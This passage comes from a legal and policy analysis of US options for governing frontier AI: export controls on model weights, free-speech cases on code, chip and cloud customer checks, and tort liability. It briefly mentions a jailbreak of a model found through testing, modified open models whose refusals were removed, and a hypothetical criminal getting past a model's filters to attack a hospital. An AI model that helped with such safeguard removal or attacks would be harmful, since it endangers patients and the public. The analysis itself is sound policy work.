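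The exclusion is also circular. Sending unpublished weights from a California data centre to Toronto is an export, but if the developer posts them for anyone in the world to download, they are published and the EAR no longer apply. This does little harm for scientific papers, since the exclusion is meant to stop export officials from regulating journals and lectures, but it is harder to defend for a file that people can run.

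### Could BIS act before publication?

BIS might try to control weights before a developer publishes them. It could send the developer an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June, requiring a licence for any export of a named set of weights. BIS could then argue that uploading them is itself an export of a controlled item, since the exclusion covers only what "has been made available" already.

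Section 734.7 weakens this argument because it lists posting on the internet as a way of publishing and doesn't require the publisher to get permission. BIS's older guidance also weakens it. A question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) dealt with a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. BIS answered that the paper was outside the EAR regardless. A scientist who published without clearance might face penalties, but under other laws.

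A letter could more safely restrict what happens before the upload, such as sending the weights to a foreign company for testing or giving foreign employees access. That would slow a release, but a developer with enough American staff and an American web host could still publish the weights.

To block publication itself, BIS would almost certainly have to amend § 734.7. It has already made two exceptions to the exclusion. One covers published encryption software, which stays under the EAR unless its source code meets the light conditions of a separate rule. The publisher must e-mail the government the code's internet address, and since 2021 this has applied only to non-standard cryptography. This notification duty is most of what remains of a system that in the 1990s required a licence to post encryption code online.

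The exception for gun files is stricter. A file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays controlled even when someone posts it online, if it is ready to insert into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. BIS could write a similar paragraph for weights above some threshold that are ready to load and run. It could do this quickly because ECRA frees it from the usual duty to take public comment.

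### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written one rule for model weights, and it deliberately excluded published weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, created a control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. California and New York later used the same figure to define a frontier model. Exporting the controlled weights would have required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for companies from the United States and a group of allies. According to WilmerHale, BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold.

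The agency justified the rule by citing intelligence assessments that advanced AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It focused on weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas training new weights takes an enormous amount of computing. Anyone who stole the weights could copy them and instantly send them anywhere. The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, which makes the June 2026 directive look even more like a departure.

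BIS exempted open weights, although on this reasoning they ought to be the worst case because nobody has to steal them. It described the exemption as "consistent with its general practice" and cited *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency. The report had recommended monitoring open models for warning signs to inform any later action. BIS judged that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the exemption. The word "currently" left the agency room to revise that judgement. Even the rule's security conditions for overseas data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), ended with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication".

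Published models also determined which closed models the rule covered. The entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one, so the threshold would "float upwards", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. The entry also excluded closed models built on published weights with limited further training, though the two law firms give different figures for the limit.

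A good argument for a floating threshold is that controlling a closed model does little if a foreign army can download a better one. But the rule compared models only by the number of operations used to train them. A developer could have used a huge amount of computing to train a mediocre model inefficiently, then published it and so freed much more capable closed models from control. That developer could have been a Chinese company, which would have given a foreign competitor some influence over what American law restricted.

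None of this was tested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November 2026 and notes that nobody had ever enforced it. The new rule mainly covers chips and overseas data centres. A future administration that wanted to control weights would have to start again, and if it included open weights, it would have to defend the control against a First Amendment challenge.

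### What courts have decided about code

No court has ruled on whether model weights are speech. The closest cases concern computer code, and the early ones arose from the encryption controls of the 1990s.

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a book on cryptography and a diskette containing source code from the book. The State Department, which then ran the encryption controls, required a licence for the diskette but not the book. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal trial judge in Washington assumed that the code was protected speech but upheld the requirement under the *O'Brien* test. He reasoned that the government was regulating what the diskette could do, and he would not second-guess its judgement that spreading cryptography would harm national security. In 1997, after the President had moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, the appeals court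 sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

Judge Krause (2026) reviews the later cases at length in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of his encryption algorithm. A divided Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, because people can read it and cryptographers prefer it for stating their ideas precisely. The panel struck down the licence requirement as a prior restraint that gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. It expressed no view on object code.

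Open-weight developers would most like to cite *Bernstein*, but it is not binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and then cancelled the rehearing as moot. California's frontier developers therefore have no Ninth Circuit precedent on the point.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan. Another professor had challenged the same encryption rules. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It chose intermediate scrutiny because code also has a practical function, and sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether the rules met that standard.

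In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer shares them with another, but a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected. The ban survived intermediate scrutiny because it targeted only the program's ability to unlock discs.

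Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, has been in court for more than a decade. The State Department told it to take its files down in 2013, and the company sued two years later. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the federal rules during the case, partly because files posted in the meantime would stay online for good even if the government won. The court did not decide the speech claim. The government settled in 2018, but New Jersey then made it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers, as the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts.

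The company lost its challenge to the New Jersey law in February 2026. Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts should not assume it does. Anyone who claims protection must show that the use of the code at issue communicates ideas. She said courts should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. The complaint didn't even make clear which of the company's files could program a printer, and the company had turned down a chance to amend it.

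Lawyers disagree about which side gained from the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that it improved technology companies' chances of winning protection, because the court accepted that some code qualifies. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether "communicative" code is covered without further proof, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey declined to respond until the Court asked it to, which suggests that at least one justice is interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the petition is still pending.

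### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that model weights are not protected speech. They favour government approval of dangerous models, and they distinguish the algorithms used to train a model from the resulting weights. Engineers write the algorithms in a readable language and discuss them with each other, so the First Amendment probably protects them. The weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one, so in Mark and Scher's view they are more like object code. Mark and Scher overstate *Bernstein* when they write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, since the panel left that question open. But *Corley*'s holding on instructions to a computer is a better precedent for them, and Krause's comparison of purely functional code to a car engine also supports their argument.

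Authorship also makes it harder to treat model weights as speech. A programmer chooses each line of source code, but an optimisation process sets the weights, and the developer could not say what most of them mean. If speech requires somebody to intend a message, it is hard to identify the message in the file.

On the other side, the strongest case for protection starts with how people use published weights. Researchers examine them to learn how models work, compare them with other models and build new ones from them. *Corley* protected object code passed between programmers even though few people can read it easily. Like weights, a table of telescope readings has no author in the ordinary sense and means little without a computer, yet a law against publishing it would surely raise a First Amendment question. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, argued after the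 June directive that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as those controls.

A language model's function is also to produce language. Its weights are partly comparable to a film file, which has the same protection as the film even though it is unreadable as numbers. The difference is that a model produces new answers instead of playing back existing work. A ban on publishing weights would still take away a tool that people use to write, much as a ban on printing presses would.

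Neither side clearly wins, and under Krause's approach the answer could differ from one release to the next. A university that publishes weights with its data, training code and a paper is plainly communicating with other researchers. A company that posts only the weights for customers to install has a weaker argument that it is communicating. The easiest course for a judge is to assume, as the court did in *Karn*, that some protection applies and go straight to intermediate scrutiny.

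### What each answer would mean for a ban

If the First Amendment fully protected model weights, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint. BIS's present system would then be hard to defend under *Freedman*, because the agency doesn't have to go to court to keep a restriction in place. Mark and Scher think a licensing system with proper safeguards could still survive, but that Congress would have to create it. A President who used IEEPA instead would face that law's exemption for informational materials.

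If weights are not speech, the First Amendment would not stop BIS from restricting their publication, and BIS could model a new exception on the one for gun files. Developers could still argue that weights don't fit the statutory definition of technology, and papers and training code would still be protected. The larger effect would be outside export law, because California and New York could ban dangerous open-weight releases outright without a First Amendment problem and would have much less need for the speech-resilient approach.

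Under intermediate scrutiny, the result would depend on whether BIS had evidence that blocking publication protects national security and burdens no more speech than necessary. A floating threshold like the Diffusion Rule's would help BIS meet the second requirement, because it would exempt models weaker than those already public. *Corley* also helps the government, because a rule based on what weights can do resembles the ban on the DVD program.

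An export rule is particularly weak here because posting a file reaches Americans and foreigners together, so a ban meant to keep weights from foreigners also stops Americans from sharing them with each other. A court might ask why the developer couldn't release them only to verified Americans. According to Krause, Defense Distributed already screens visitors to its website and turns away those outside the United States. A release only to verified Americans is not an export, so BIS could not forbid it, but any one of thousands of recipients could then repost the file.

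### Copies and foreign models

An order can do little after publication. American websites could take the files down, but CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the original developer cannot control who has copies or how they change them. For example, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of modified versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, have had the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests removed.

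OpenAI had delayed releasing gpt-oss for extra testing and had itself tried fine-tuning the model for malicious tasks. It released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than what was already available. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests. An American ban on gpt-oss would have kept that level of capability off the internet for less than three months.

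BIS has limited power over such releases. Under the Diffusion Rule, it claimed jurisdiction over closed weights trained abroad in data centres containing certain equipment subject to American export controls, but it exempted published weights, including those trained abroad. Without that exemption, BIS could in theory have penalised a Chinese developer for publishing weights, but the files would still have been on servers around the world.

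A ban could therefore do the most good when an American developer is about to publish a model well ahead of every open one. NTIA expected open models to match the leading closed ones within months or years, which is roughly the delay a ban might achieve. A few months could be enough to fix software flaws that a model can exploit. The same delay would help much less against a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, unless governments used the time to prepare.

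## Can chip controls and cloud customer checks reach training inside the United States?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, though anyone can copy the weights once they are public. Rules on chips can take effect before a model exists. They also avoid the argument over whether a chatbot's answer or a posted file is an export, because chips are physical goods.

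Officials who want to know who is training large models could start by asking a few dozen companies, because few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and only a handful of factories can make them. Those factories need equipment from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. McGuire (2025) testified to Congress that this equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

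The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because selling computer time is conduct rather than speech. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule makes a seller verify who its customers are and sometimes report what they do. It doesn't require anyone to give an opinion about catastrophic risk, and it doesn't limit what a model may output. Banks have followed similar rules for decades.

The federal government already uses chips as a point of control, but almost entirely against foreign customers.

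### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has mostly tightened the restrictions since then. But in January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began deciding case by case, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out.

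A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. BIS's cloud opinions put both hosted software and rented computing power outside the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips lawfully and sell time on them to a firm in Beijing.

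An interim final rule has restricted this business since 19 November 2026. Such a rule takes effect at once, and the agency accepts comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

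The rule adds an "end-use control", a licence requirement that depends on what somebody will do with an item, rather than treating chip rental as an export. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The most important of these countries is China. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something will happen, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

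"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip.

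The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre abroad that imported its chips for local customers needs a licence once it starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees, are exempt.

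Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must all investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised companies to check who owned a customer and whether it was incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began. The bureau also listed it as a warning sign if a cloud customer could not confirm that its own users were not Chinese companies.

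The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. A company headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, needs no licence under this part of the rule if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia, but it must still watch for Chinese customers above the limit.

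None of this applies to an American company training a model in Texas. Although the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to "overseas data centers" and in another to data centres "wherever located", the licence requirement covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Texas and the chip stays there, none of these has happened. On that reading, the rule probably doesn't apply even if the data centre rents the chip to a Chinese company.

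### The bills in Congress

Congress has also been working on the rental gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the bill defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The bill would therefore cover a company in Shanghai that rents chips in Virginia. It would let BIS choose which countries, items and uses to restrict. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. A narrower Senate proposal, described in MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*, would cover only people and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

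The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law. It would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows several methods, including electronic signals that the chip answers to show roughly where it is and periodic inspections of the site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, makes the fair point that an operator warned of an inspection can move chips beforehand. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, which is very little for a national tracking system.

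By 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Act and two others, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the three have a good chance of becoming law. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them, but the AI Overwatch Act also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

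The Chip Security Act applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so a chip that never leaves the United States would need no tracking. Nvidia's own policy has the same limit. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies to run software that can track their processors for American government audits, but only outside the United States.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customer checks

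The government came closest to a KYC rule for American data centres in January 2024, when Commerce proposed one for "infrastructure as a service". Providers of this service rent out computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software.

An American provider would have had to find out whether each new customer, or anyone who ultimately owned the account, was foreign. If so, it would have had to collect and verify the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have had the same duties. Providers would have had to certify their procedures to Commerce each year, and Commerce could have barred or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

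The proposal would separately have required providers to report any foreign customer's transaction that they knew could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. Reports would normally have been due within 15 days and would have identified the customer and described the training run. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for this requirement, initially defined such models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of chips that met a minimum size.

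The legal basis was IEEPA, which covers dealings that involve a foreign interest, so the checks ended once a provider established that a customer was American. Two executive orders applied IEEPA to cloud computing. President Trump's order, signed in January 2021, covered the identity checks, and President Biden's covered the AI reports.

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final one. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI reports. Trump's 2021 order could still support the identity checks if Commerce wanted to revive them.

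Members of Congress were still trying to fill the gap in June 2026, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), now before the House as H.R. 9546. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. In the same release, Moolenaar says the bill will require companies to verify their users' identity, which is much stronger than voluntary reporting. Either version would concern foreign adversaries.

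### What a domestic law would need

Congress would have to pass a new statute to require KYC checks for domestic training. Export law and IEEPA both depend on a foreign element, which is missing when an American developer rents American chips to serve American customers. Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce, which easily covers a market in rented computing.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required similar customer checks by anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer of any nationality used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down that customer's computing promptly.

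The shutdown provision is important because identity checks alone do not stop a training run. Officials already know who Anthropic and OpenAI are. For those companies, a KYC law would add independent evidence of when a large run starts and how big it is, which officials could compare with the developer's own reports. Officials would learn more from the law about developers they have never heard of, such as a start-up below the state laws' revenue threshold or a group running stolen weights. For the law to delay a dangerous model, Congress would also have to define what makes a training run unlawful and who may order a provider to suspend it.

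### Privacy limits on customer checks

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches limits how the government can collect business records. The best precedent for KYC is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. That law made banks keep records of customers and report domestic cash transactions above $10,000. The Court reasoned that banks were parties to the transactions, and that the duty to keep records was not itself a search because officials still needed legal process to see the records.

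A cloud company is in much the same position as a bank. It is a party to the rental and knows who pays, and a law requiring it to report rentals above some very large size would resemble the rule on large cash transactions. But two justices in the *Shultz* majority warned that reports reaching much further into people's affairs would raise harder questions. A law requiring a report on every small customer would invite that objection.

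In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The city could still require hotels to keep registers, but it had to give them a chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. Cloud companies would get the same protection, so a KYC law should let them challenge a subpoena before they hand over records. In 2019 a federal trial judge in New York relied partly on *Patel* when he suspended a city law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to turn over data on their hosts every month. That decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a law requiring companies to regularly turn over bulk customer data can fail even when *Shultz* seems to support it.

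Customers have a separate interest in privacy. Courts long assumed that people lose their privacy in records they let a company hold, but *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that rule. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing where a suspect's phone had been, and the Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant because such records give a detailed picture of a person's life. The Court said it was not changing the rule for ordinary business records.

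Under *Carpenter*, the name of a company that rented 29,000 chips and the dates of the rental look like ordinary business records, and they reveal nothing about anyone's family or religion. An official would probably need a warrant to get the customer's training data, its code or its conversations with the model. A regulator can estimate the size of a training run without any of these.

Congress would also have to deal with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. That law limits what cloud providers and other companies offering "computer storage or processing services" to the public may tell the government about their customers. The government can subpoena a customer's name, address and payment details, but it needs a court order for many other records and, in practice, a warrant for stored content. A provider generally can't volunteer any of this information, except in cases such as an emergency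 or when the customer consents. The Cloud Security Act's sponsors cite this prohibition as the reason for their bill.

Only Congress can write an exception into the federal statute, so a California or New York law that made cloud companies routinely report on their customers would risk conflicting with federal law. A state could more safely require providers to keep records that it could then subpoena or, as SB 53 does, require the customers to report on themselves.

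### When a rule about chips becomes a rule about speech

Newspapers need paper and ink the way AI developers need chips. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that publications used, although nobody had shown that the state meant to punish the press. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of these supplies each year, so only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers owed any tax in 1974. The Court would have accepted a general sales tax, but it reasoned that a tax on the press alone, and in practice on only a few newspapers, gave the state too easy a way to threaten them.

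A frontier developer could argue that a KYC law for large AI training runs does the same. The law applies to an input the developer needs to make a system that produces language, and only a few companies use enough of it to be covered. If a court agreed that training a language model is part of producing speech, the small number of companies covered would count against the government.

The comparison has weaknesses. Minnesota singled out large newspapers to raise money it could have raised from everyone. Congress would single out large training runs because it thinks they create the danger, and the Court left room for special treatment justified by some special characteristic of the press. An identity check also burdens a customer far less than a tax that takes a share of its budget.

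Congress could reduce the risk further by covering every customer who rents more than a certain amount of computing, whether to build a chatbot, forecast the weather or search for new drugs. The rule would then resemble the health law in *Arcara*, which happened to apply to a bookshop. Congress's rule would cover some harmless customers, but very few of them rent tens of thousands of AI chips at once. An order to suspend a particular training run would be more open to challenge than the checks, especially if officials justified it by the content the finished model might produce.

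### What a provider would see

An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would take about 69 million chip-hours. A developer could do it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips.

Suppose someone downloads published weights and modifies them with 10^22 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, so 10^22 operations could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion more tokens. Many modifications, including those that remove a model's refusals, take far fewer operations.

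| | Training run, 10^26 operations | Modification, 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | About 69 million chip-hours | About 6,900 chip-hours |
| One way to do it | 29,000 chips for 100 days | 64 chips for four and a half days |
| Cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | About $140 million | About $14,000 |
| H100 capacity compared with the November rule's limit | About 38 times the limit | About one-twelfth of the limit |

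A cloud provider would almost certainly notice the large run. The customer would negotiate for months and reserve a whole cluster with fast connections between the chips. The chips would then run near their limit day and night, drawing perhaps 40 megawatts with their servers and cooling. From the number of chips, their rated speed and the length of the rental, the provider could calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. For this run, the maximum would be about 2.5 × 10^26, which is higher than the actual count because useful work is only 40% of the peak. This estimate is accurate enough to decide whether to file a report, and the provider can make it without looking at the customer's data.

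A developer could try to hide the run by renting smaller clusters from several providers. This would probably make training slower and harder to manage, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A KYC law could count linked data centres together, as the November rule does, but the providers would need a way to learn that they share a customer. Someone, most likely a federal agency, would have to combine their reports.

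The cloud provider would still not know whether the model was dangerous. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing, but Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the released model, not by measuring how much computing Anthropic used.

The modification looks like ordinary business. Sixty-four chips are eight standard servers, and university laboratories, start-ups and hobbyists with some money rent that much for many reasons. A patient customer could do the same work on one server in 36 days. The invoice and pattern of use would look the same whether the customer was removing a model's safeguards or teaching it Portuguese.

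The threshold would have to be 10,000 times lower to catch the modification. Providers would then have to report on a huge number of lawful customers, which would weaken the comparison with large cash transactions in *Shultz*. The lower threshold would also affect researchers who want to work anonymously, and the First Amendment protects some anonymous publication. The government would receive far more reports than it could usefully read. Even the November rule, which is aimed at foreign adversaries, wouldn't cover a Chinese company that rented only these 64 chips.

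### When the developer owns the chips

A know-your-customer (KYC) law for cloud companies works only when a company sells computing to a customer. Google is one of the largest cloud providers, but it trains its own models in data centres it runs, on chips it designed. Requiring it to verify its own identity would give officials no new information. A law that covered only rented computing would also give other developers with enough money a reason to buy their own chips.

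Congress could extend the checks to chip sales by requiring Nvidia to report any American customer that buys more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips. The reports would show who has the capacity for a frontier run, but not when a run takes place. A buyer of 29,000 chips could complete about 18 runs of 10^26 operations in five years, or use the chips only to answer customers' questions. Sales reports would also miss chips that a company designs for itself.

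The remaining option is to require whoever operates a large cluster, including a developer that owns one, to register the site and report large training runs. But a developer that owns its cluster would then be reporting on itself, as it does under SB 53, and officials would not hear from an independent seller. They would need to inspect the site or its records to check the reports.

Inspectors probably couldn't visit a company without notice or a warrant. The Supreme Court allows routine warrantless inspections in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four (liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels. Congress could instead provide for administrative warrants, which the Court accepted for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). An inspector can get one by showing that the visit follows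 a reasonable inspection plan, without evidence that the company has broken the law.

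## Can tort liability make developers answer for catastrophic harm?

Tort law is a set of mostly judge-made rules that let injured people sue for damages. A company that expects to pay for harm its models cause has a reason to be careful before releasing them. Tort law needs no inspectors, and it already covers every AI developer in the United States, including one that trains on its own chips and sells only to Americans. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects it to be the main law governing frontier AI until legislatures pass stronger rules.

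A plaintiff can choose among three routes. Negligence requires proof that the developer was careless. Product liability covers defects in something a company sells, and some versions don't require proof of carelessness. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, makes whoever carries out the activity pay even if they took every reasonable precaution.

One example can test all three. Suppose a criminal with modest skills gets around a closed model's filters, finds a flaw in a hospital network's software and has the model write code to exploit it. The attack shuts down the network's systems for five days. An ambulance has to take a heart patient to a more distant hospital, and she dies on the way. The hospital network loses revenue and pays to rebuild its systems. The police never identify the criminal, so the patient's family and the hospital network both sue the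 developer.

### The hospital attack as a negligence case

Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. To win a negligence claim, plaintiffs must show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates.

People generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical injury, but judges narrow the duty when the immediate danger comes from someone else. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether their customers hold driving licences. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to impose a duty on gun manufacturers whose careless marketing had allegedly fed the illegal market, partly because the manufacturers were so remote from the shootings. The family's best reply is that a gun maker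 loses control of a gun when it sells it, while the developer of a closed model handles each of the attacker's requests and can refuse them or suspend the account.

Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to claim, as some in the industry do, that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for its misuse. But he accepts that courts may need to limit the developer's duty, because such a model has so many foreseeable misuses. For example, it would be strange to make a developer pay for a hacker's crimes because its model had taught him to program.

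Courts usually judge breach by comparing costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is negligent when the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the injury's size. Suppose a better filter would cost $5 million a year, including the cost of wrongly refusing harmless requests, and would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million attack on a hospital from 10% to 2%. The filter would prevent $8 million in expected harm a year, so leaving it out would be negligent.

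The plaintiffs have to identify a precaution of this kind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law doesn't count a decision not to build or release the model as one. Ramakrishnan, however, expects negligence to cover some careless release decisions. If Weil is right, negligence can make a developer improve its filters but can't make it withhold a model that no filter makes safe.

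Developers hold most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) criticises many AI laboratories for revealing too little about their safety measures, testing and governance. The state disclosure laws help plaintiffs because a jury could compare a company's published framework with what it did. In California, plaintiffs could also argue that a company that broke its framework violated SB 53 and should therefore be presumed negligent. Following common industry practice would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of their competitors had none either.

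Liability also gives developers a reason not to look for danger. A company that tests its model and records a worrying result has created evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes liability partly perverse as a way of governing frontier AI, since the public relies on developers to discover the risks. This problem is one of his main reasons for also wanting regulation that applies before release.

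The plaintiffs must then prove that the attack would have failed without the developer's carelessness. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws. That argument would help a developer most at this stage. If the criminal could have switched to another model and done the same damage, the bad filter did not cause the harm. But the developer of a closed model may have a record of every request, which would let the plaintiffs show exactly how much help the criminal received.

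Someone else's deliberate crime does not automatically end the developer's responsibility. Courts generally ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the developer's conduct careless. For example, a burglar's crime does not excuse a landlord who ignored a broken lock. Frontier developers test their models for hacking ability, and the state laws require the large ones to assess the risk of cyberattack, so they would struggle to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable.

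A developer could still argue that it had no reason to suspect the user who caused the harm. In a federal suit, a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

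Even a successful plaintiff may not recover full damages. In many states the jury divides responsibility among everyone at fault, so the hospital network would recover less if it had ignored a software update. Some states also let the jury assign a share of the fault to the missing criminal, and the plaintiffs may never collect that share of the damages.

The hospital network faces another obstacle, because negligence law rarely compensates financial loss without physical injury or property damage. The patient's death plainly qualifies as an injury, but courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income they lost after an enormous gas leak drove thousands of residents from the area.

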